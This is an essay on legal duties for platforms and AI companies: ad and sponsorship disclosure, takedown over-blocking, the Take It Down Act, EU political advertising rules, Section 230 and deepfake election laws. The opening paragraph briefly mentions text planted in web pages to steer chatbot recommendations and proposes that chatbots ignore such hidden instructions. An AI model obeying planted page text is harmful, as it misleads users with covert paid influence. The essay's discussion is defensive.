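A sponsorship notice cannot cover text planted in web pages to sway a chatbot's answer, because the AI company could truthfully say that nobody had paid it. Strict labelling might make planting more attractive, since users would see the planted text as the chatbot's own judgment. A duty of reasonable care would work better. The company would have to make its chatbot ignore instructions hidden in web pages, show which pages an answer relies on, and avoid basing a recommendation on the seller's site alone. It could not reasonably be expected to guarantee that every page the chatbot reads is honest.

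### What the law already requires

In the US, the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices applies to companies that run chatbots as it does to other businesses. The FTC's endorsement guides require people who recommend a product to disclose any connection with the seller that the audience would not expect, and the FTC's *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019) explains this duty to influencers. A chatbot that recommends a hotel for a commission does much the same thing, though the guides were written for human endorsers and advertisers. The FTC's 2015 policy on native advertising, meaning ads that resemble the material around them, treats an ad as deceptive if its format misleads people about whether it is an ad. The closest precedent is probably a 2013 letter in which FTC staff told search engines to separate paid results clearly from unpaid ones, and to disclose them aloud when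 a voice assistant reads out the results.

EU law is more specific. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from passing off paid promotion as editorial content, and from presenting search results without disclosing payments for a higher ranking. The second ban clearly fits AI Mode, and arguably fits a chatbot asked to find a hotel. The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to show on whose behalf an ad appears and who paid for it, if that is someone else. But it defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, so a private answer to one person may fall outside it.

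In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on hidden political influence over chatbot answers. Companies whose chatbots give answers reflecting "ideological objectives" may break the FTC Act (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). Developers who alter their models' output to satisfy state AI laws without clearly telling users could also be at risk (PYMNTS, 2026, *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict*). If an undisclosed change made to comply with a state law can be deceptive, an undisclosed change made for a hotel's €63 should be an easier case, because the payment is in the company's accounts and the user has a booking that resulted from it.

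## What do gatekeeper duties cost, and where have courts stopped them?

Requiring a chatbot to name whoever paid for its answer would cost little and would not stop anyone from speaking. Stronger duties can hurt people who have deceived no one, because intermediaries may remove lawful material, stop selling to a whole class of customers, or face costs that only large firms can absorb. US courts have generally accepted duties to ask questions and disclose the answers, but have blocked several state laws against deceptive political speech.

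### When removal is the safe choice

The best evidence on over-blocking comes from copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American website or search engine owes no damages for its users' piracy if it promptly removes the material, or the link to it, after receiving a notice from the copyright owner. A company loses this protection if it ignores a valid notice, but obeying a bad one usually means losing only a single link.

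Google received 734 copyright notices over several years from March 2002, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre. By 2013 copyright owners were using software to find and report links, and Google Search received about 108 million removal requests in six months, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*.

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017) checked a random sample of 1,827 takedown requests, drawn from a set of 288,675 notices, against the material each one targeted, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*. About 28% were questionable. In roughly 4%, the link clearly did not lead to the work named in the notice. The other questionable requests had problems such as a vague description of the work or a fair chance that the use was lawful.

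TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reported that Google acted on 97.5% of requests at the time. Even if every request it refused was questionable, it still granted about nine in ten of the questionable ones. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders made more mistakes on average than software did. But software sent too many notices for anyone to look at the material.

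The 28% figure may not represent the notices other companies receive. A blog post from Nova Southeastern University, *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, objected that the notices studied went mostly to Google. A questionable notice can also turn out to be valid. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), reviewing the research, noted that many of the authors had a particular interest in protecting free expression, and hoped for more data on companies that ignore valid notices.

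Deceptive ads would be easier to handle than pirated songs in some cases and harder in others. The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) argues that automated removal makes sense for an unambiguous copy but not where someone has to judge whether a complaint is valid. Once Gisele Bündchen has reported one fake video, software can find the copies. But the seller of a legitimate cream could also report a rival's truthful ad as fraudulent, and a platform that faced fines only for leaving ads up would have little reason to investigate before removing it.

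### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

The Take It Down Act gives US platforms an even stronger reason to remove material. It covers intimate images, including AI-made ones, published without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

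Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a reported image falls under the Act. If the FTC were certain to catch every violation, leaving the image up would cost $531 on average, far more than almost any photo earns. It would be rational to remove nearly everything reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the system threatens free expression, privacy and due process.

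The case for the Act is that platforms often do nothing without legal pressure. Researchers at the University of Michigan School of Information posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within about a day, and none of the other 25 within three weeks. The experiment was small and covered only one platform. One of the researchers asked what other content might come down along with the images the Act targets.

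Nobody can answer that yet, because the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points this out and urges them to publish the figures voluntarily. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the day enforcement began, and Newsroom America reported that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen sites. In September the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. These complaints will show where platforms removed too little, but people whose lawful photos are removed have no equivalent place to complain.

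The Act may also not reach some victims. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that reporting forms varied widely and could be hard to find. Bluesky, for instance, did not appear to let people without an account report an image.

### Why Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU

An intermediary can also avoid a duty by refusing a whole category of customers. In 1946 the FCC told radio stations not to avoid their sponsorship checks by turning away political programmes. Google and Meta took a similar step in the EU in 2025, when they stopped accepting political ads.

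The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025. It applies to any political ad shown in the EU, wherever the sponsor is based (Osborne Clarke, 2025). Each ad must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and gives access to a notice with further details, such as the amount paid. Online ads may be targeted only with personal data that people gave directly to the publisher and explicitly agreed to let it use for political advertising. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

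The definition of a political ad covers almost anything a party or candidate pays for, and any ad from anyone else that is likely, and intended, to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. A charity that advertises against a pesticide while parliament debates a ban could fall under the rules.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would withdraw from political advertising in the EU (Kroeber-Riel, *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, 2024). It warned that the definition of political advertising could include so many ads about issues that it would struggle to identify them reliably, according to Search Engine Land's *Google to halt political ads in EU over new regulations*. Meta followed in July 2025, citing operational problems and legal uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *Extensive regulation kills digital political advertising in EU* (2025).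 The campaign group Who Targets Me says in *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* that Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting.

Google had verified political advertisers in the EU and published who paid for their ads since 2019, so naming the sponsor was probably not the main obstacle. The European Commission maintained that the regulation neither bans political ads nor controls their content. It published detailed guidance in October 2025, after both companies had announced that they were leaving.

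The money helps explain their choice. Pulse-Z puts the lost spending at about €87 million, an unsourced estimate based on some 30,000 ads during the 2024 European elections. The maximum fine on Meta, 6% of its 2024 revenue, would have been about $9.9 billion. A 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of about $99 million, which is roughly what both companies together earned from the ads if Pulse-Z's estimate is about right. Even a company that meant to comply could conclude that the business was not worth the risk.

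### Who lost the audience

It is less clear who lost most from the withdrawal. EDMO's *A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google* (2025) compared parties' ad spending and targeting before the 2024 European elections, which provides a baseline. But researchers can no longer repeat the comparison, because the companies have stopped selling the ads it covered.

Who Targets Me argued that nobody gained from the ad ban, including voters and charities. Its *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* (2025) points out that people had exaggerated how persuasive Facebook ads were. An analyst told Pulse-Z that civil society groups as well as politicians had lost a way to raise funds. Established politicians can still reach their existing followers for free, but new parties and small charities have few followers and used ads to find more. The burden probably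 fell hardest on newcomers, though this is an inference from how social media works, not a measured result.

Much of the activity moved to unpaid posts and deals with influencers, according to Pulse-Z. This could make hidden sponsorship harder to find, since a paid influencer's video does not appear in a public ad library unless someone declares it. A ban on political ads also relies on the platform to recognise them. Facebook's earlier checks failed mainly on ads that buyers had not declared, and buyers can still try to run undeclared political ads under a ban. The withdrawal was therefore more reliable at removing advertisers who were willing to identify themselves than those who were not.

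A narrower definition might have kept the platforms in the market. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* defends the regulation's purpose on the grounds that a decade of voluntary transparency had produced no consistent standard. That is a good argument for requiring labels, but it doesn't show that labels had to be combined with strict limits on targeting.

### Who can afford to comply

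Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. Every platform needs a reporting form, written procedures, a lawyer and staff who can meet a 48-hour deadline. If these cost $500,000 a year, they would take 0.05% of revenue at a platform that brings in $1 billion and 10% at one that brings in $5 million. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser in the world would cost $2 billion, about 1.2% of its 2024 revenue.

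Identity checks also burden small advertisers more than large ones. If proving an identity takes $50 worth of an advertiser's time, that equals half the budget of a $100 campaign but only 0.05% of a $100,000 one. Some small advertisers will give up, leaving more of the market to big brands and to fraudsters who forge documents in bulk.

There is little direct evidence that gatekeeper duties concentrate markets, but the copyright studies show that firms handle the same law very differently. According to the World Intermediary Liability Map's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), the report by Urban and colleagues drew on confidential interviews as well as takedown notices. It found that many services still received few enough notices for a person to read each one, while the largest used automated systems. Small firms would struggle if courts or legislators treated those systems as the minimum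 standard.

Legislators often respond with a size threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for the largest platforms, and California's labelling rule for platforms exempts small ones. The Take It Down Act has no size threshold, because an intimate image can do great harm on a small site. Thresholds protect small firms, but fraudsters can also use them to find services that make fewer checks. This is less of a problem for paid ads, because scams need a large audience, which small platforms lack.

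### Section 230 and state removal laws

In the United States, the first legal obstacle to many of these duties is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, overriding the Prodigy ruling. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. It does not apply to copyright or federal criminal law. Congress can still add new duties, as it did with the Take It Down Act, but Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws.

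California tested this limit in 2024 with AB 2655, which told large platforms to block or label "materially deceptive" election content and to give Californians a way to report it. X and the video platform Rumble sued. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that Section 230 overrides the law and barred the state from enforcing any of it against the two companies. Judge John Mendez did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026.

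Since 2023 a federal law, the INFORM Consumers Act, has required online marketplaces to verify the bank account, tax number and contact details of high-volume sellers. California added further duties in SB 1144. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of technology companies, is asking a court to strike down SB 1144, arguing that the INFORM Act and Section 230 override parts of it. If NetChoice wins, states will have little room to add to the verification duties Congress has set.

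### Does Section 230 cover ads and AI output?

Section 230 has usually, but not always, protected platforms from claims over other people's ads. In Calise v. Meta (2024), users who had lost money to scam ads on Facebook sued Meta. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 blocked claims such as negligence. But it allowed the claim that Meta had broken a promise in its own terms of service to act against scams, because that duty came from the contract and not from Meta's role as a publisher. As a result, Meta now argues in court that its terms contain no such promise.

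The second gap concerns ads that the platform itself helps to create. The Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta over ads that used his face in fake endorsements, much like the Bündchen ads. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, because Meta's advertising tools might have helped to create the misleading content. A platform has an even weaker claim that an ad is entirely someone else's when its software rewrites the advertiser's text and adds AI-generated people, as Meta's did in the Reuters test.

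Some plaintiffs now challenge the design of a service instead of particular items on it. A Minnesota judge let the state proceed with a suit claiming that TikTok built its features to be addictive, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). A similar suit over ads might claim that an auction steers scam ads to the people most likely to respond. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to take action against ad-optimisation practices that may spread impersonation scams, Newsroom America reported.

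The Ninth Circuit (2026) ruled that Meta had to wait for a final judgment before appealing a decision that denied it Section 230 protection. Early losses are now more serious for platforms, because plaintiffs may obtain a company's internal records before it can appeal. In Meta's case, those records have been the best evidence of how it handled scam ads.

AI output is more exposed to liability than ads are. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that another party provided, and a chatbot's answer is largely the product of the company's own model. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that such output might fall outside Section 230's protection, but higher courts have yet to settle the point. A provider could reply that the user supplied the prompt and the model only carried it out. That defence is plausible when a user dictates a false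 advertisement word for word, but weak when a Sponsored Agent generates its own sales pitch.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that a California ruling from August 2026 casts doubt on whether a company that loses Section 230 protection because the words are its own will get First Amendment protection as a speaker instead. The judge refused to block a state law that stops platforms from giving children personalised feeds without a parent's consent.

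### Election deepfakes and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. The main test of how it applies to deepfakes is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad, which he labelled a parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the video and in September signed AB 2655 and a second law, AB 2839, which applied to the people who distribute such material. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

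AB 2839 prohibited election material that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received the material could sue. Parody was lawful only with a disclaimer, which Kohls said was too large to fit on his videos.

Judge Mendez struck the law down in August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He reasoned as follows:

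1. The law applied to speech because of its subject, and it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny.
2. It did not fit the traditional exceptions for fraud and defamation. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered for it, and usually only the injured person can sue for defamation.
3. California did have a compelling interest in protecting elections. The judge cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.
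4. The law was still broader than necessary, because other measures would restrict less speech.

The third step matters for later laws because it means a state can justify some restriction on deepfakes. The judge suggested that a narrower law could cover only falsehoods that actually cause voter interference or intimidation, or only false statements about when, where and how to vote. Or it could let only the candidates who were harmed sue. The Biden calls, which urged people to stay at home, would probably come close to causing voter interference, but the Harris video would not.

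The fourth step is less convincing where the judge gave weight to fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts, as a less restrictive remedy. California's expert had answered that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast to counter. Experiments on deepfake warnings support this, since viewers who believed the warning were still influenced by the video. But the law would probably have failed anyway, because the court also found it too vague and held that the compulsory disclaimer placed an undue burden on satire by threatening to "kill the joke".

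Courts in two other states have reached similar results. Hawaii banned the reckless distribution of deceptive election ads unless they carried a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park held the ban unconstitutional in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). She too found that the law discriminated by content and speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

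Montana's 2025 law applied only in the 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, had sent mailers with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the law violated the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). These mailers are a harder case than the Harris parody because a voter might well have taken the images for real photographs.

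### Minnesota's laws are still in force

Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake in the 90 days before an election if the person knows it is fake and means to hurt a candidate or influence the result. X sued, arguing that Section 230 and the First Amendment invalidate the law. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino threw out the Section 230 claim but did not rule on the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reported that she found X had not shown a risk of harm that would entitle it to sue. The decision leaves open whether Section 230 would protect a platform if Minnesota prosecuted it.

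In a separate suit, Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the same law. A federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to suspend it because Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The law's survival so far is therefore little evidence that it is constitutional, and the rulings in California, Hawaii and Montana suggest that it is at risk of being struck down.

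A second Minnesota law applies to the makers of AI tools. It bans AI services that turn photos of real people into fake nudes, and only one legislator voted against it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued five days before the ban took effect in August 2026. The court twice refused to block the law, in part because xAI had waited so long to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought this law would be easier to defend than California's, because political speech gets stronger protection than fake intimate images.

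### What Cox v. Sony changed

These laws would be unnecessary if ordinary liability rules made companies answer for customers they knew were breaking the law. In March 2026 the Supreme Court largely ruled out that kind of liability for copyright. Sony and other music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices that its subscribers were pirating songs. They argued that Cox kept repeat offenders because they paid their bills, while it cut off customers who didn't pay. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

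The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. A provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Continuing to serve a customer it knows is infringing is not enough to make a provider liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept other grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

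Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* says the Cox ruling could affect social media and generative AI. If courts borrowed its test, a voice-cloning company would not be liable as long as its tool had general uses and it didn't promote impersonation, even if it knew that some customers were fraudsters. But Cox interprets only copyright law. The FTC still holds that a supplier breaks the law if it knew or had reason to know that a buyer would use its product to deceive, and a legislature can write a stricter rule than judges will infer.

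The decision should also reduce over-blocking, because a provider that is no longer liable for its customers' piracy has less reason to obey a faulty notice. Copyright owners with valid complaints also lose leverage over providers.

### Washington against the states

Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. The federal government has meanwhile tried to limit state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on it, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the FTC to explain when a state rule that changes a model's truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deception, which led to the policy the agency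 proposed in July 2026.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the duties states impose remain in force until a court or Congress removes them. The threat may still discourage legislators, and it is easier to make against a law that alters what a model says than against one that requires a company to check who its customers are.

### Which duties have survived in the United States

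| Duty | Where it came from | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark paid articles as advertisements | Congress, 1912 | Upheld, as a condition of cheap postage |
| Search government records for foreign sponsors | FCC, 2021 | Struck down in 2022, because Congress had not authorised it |
| Ask sponsors whether they act for a foreign government | FCC, 2024 | Upheld in 2025 |
| Disclose what data trained an AI model | California | Court refused to block it; on appeal |
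| Estimate whether users are children | California | Appeals court would not block the whole duty |
| Block or label deceptive election posts | California, AB 2655 | Blocked for X and Rumble under Section 230; on appeal |
| Refrain from sharing deceptive election media | California, Hawaii, Montana | Held unconstitutional |
| Refrain from sharing election deepfakes | Minnesota | In force; First Amendment question undecided |
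| Refuse to make fake nudes | Minnesota | In force; court refused to block it |
| Cut off customers known to be pirates | Judge-made copyright rule | Rejected by the Supreme Court |

xAI also brought the training-data case, which Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes. The ruling on children's ages went partly against NetChoice, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026).

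Duties to ask or disclose have done better in court than duties to judge whether political speech is deceptive, partly because asking about a customer doesn't require the state or the company to decide what is true. But the details of a compulsory notice matter. Courts accepted a one-page form for broadcasters and rejected a disclaimer that would have covered a satirist's screen.

Several of the laws that have survived in court have done so only provisionally. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show, but it also made it harder to strike down an entire law before anyone has applied it. For that reason, Florida's law restricting those choices has not been struck down. The judge thought parts of it were "literally impossible" to obey but sent the case to trial, as Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says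 Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey*.

Most deceptive ads are not political. The First Amendment is a smaller obstacle to regulating these ads because it doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising. If a state required an ad network to verify the seller of an anti-wrinkle cream, Section 230 would be a bigger obstacle.

### The EU regulates the system instead of the message

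The EU, like the United States, limits platforms' liability for users' content. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, and governments may not require it to monitor everything its users post. Once it learns of illegal content, it must act quickly or lose this protection, whereas Section 230 usually protects an American platform even after a complaint.

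The bigger difference is that the largest platforms and search engines must also assess each year how their services, including their advertising systems, could contribute to harms such as fraud or election manipulation, and then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An outside auditor checks this work, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A single deceptive ad doesn't break this rule, but a platform could be in breach if it knew its auction favoured fraudsters and did nothing.

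These platforms must also keep a public, searchable archive of the ads they run and who paid for them. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly over this archive. It found that searches took too long and that the records left out the content and topic of ads and the legal entity that had paid. The fine also covered X's blue checkmark, which had once shown that X had confirmed an account's owner. X now sold it without meaningfully checking buyers' identities, which the Commission considered deceptive.

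In the X case, the Commission did not have to decide whether any post was true, which was the question that led to California's defeat. The case still took two years, even though X had broken a clear rule on archives. The broader duty to reduce risks is harder to enforce, because the company writes the first assessment of its own risks and can argue at length about which steps are reasonable.
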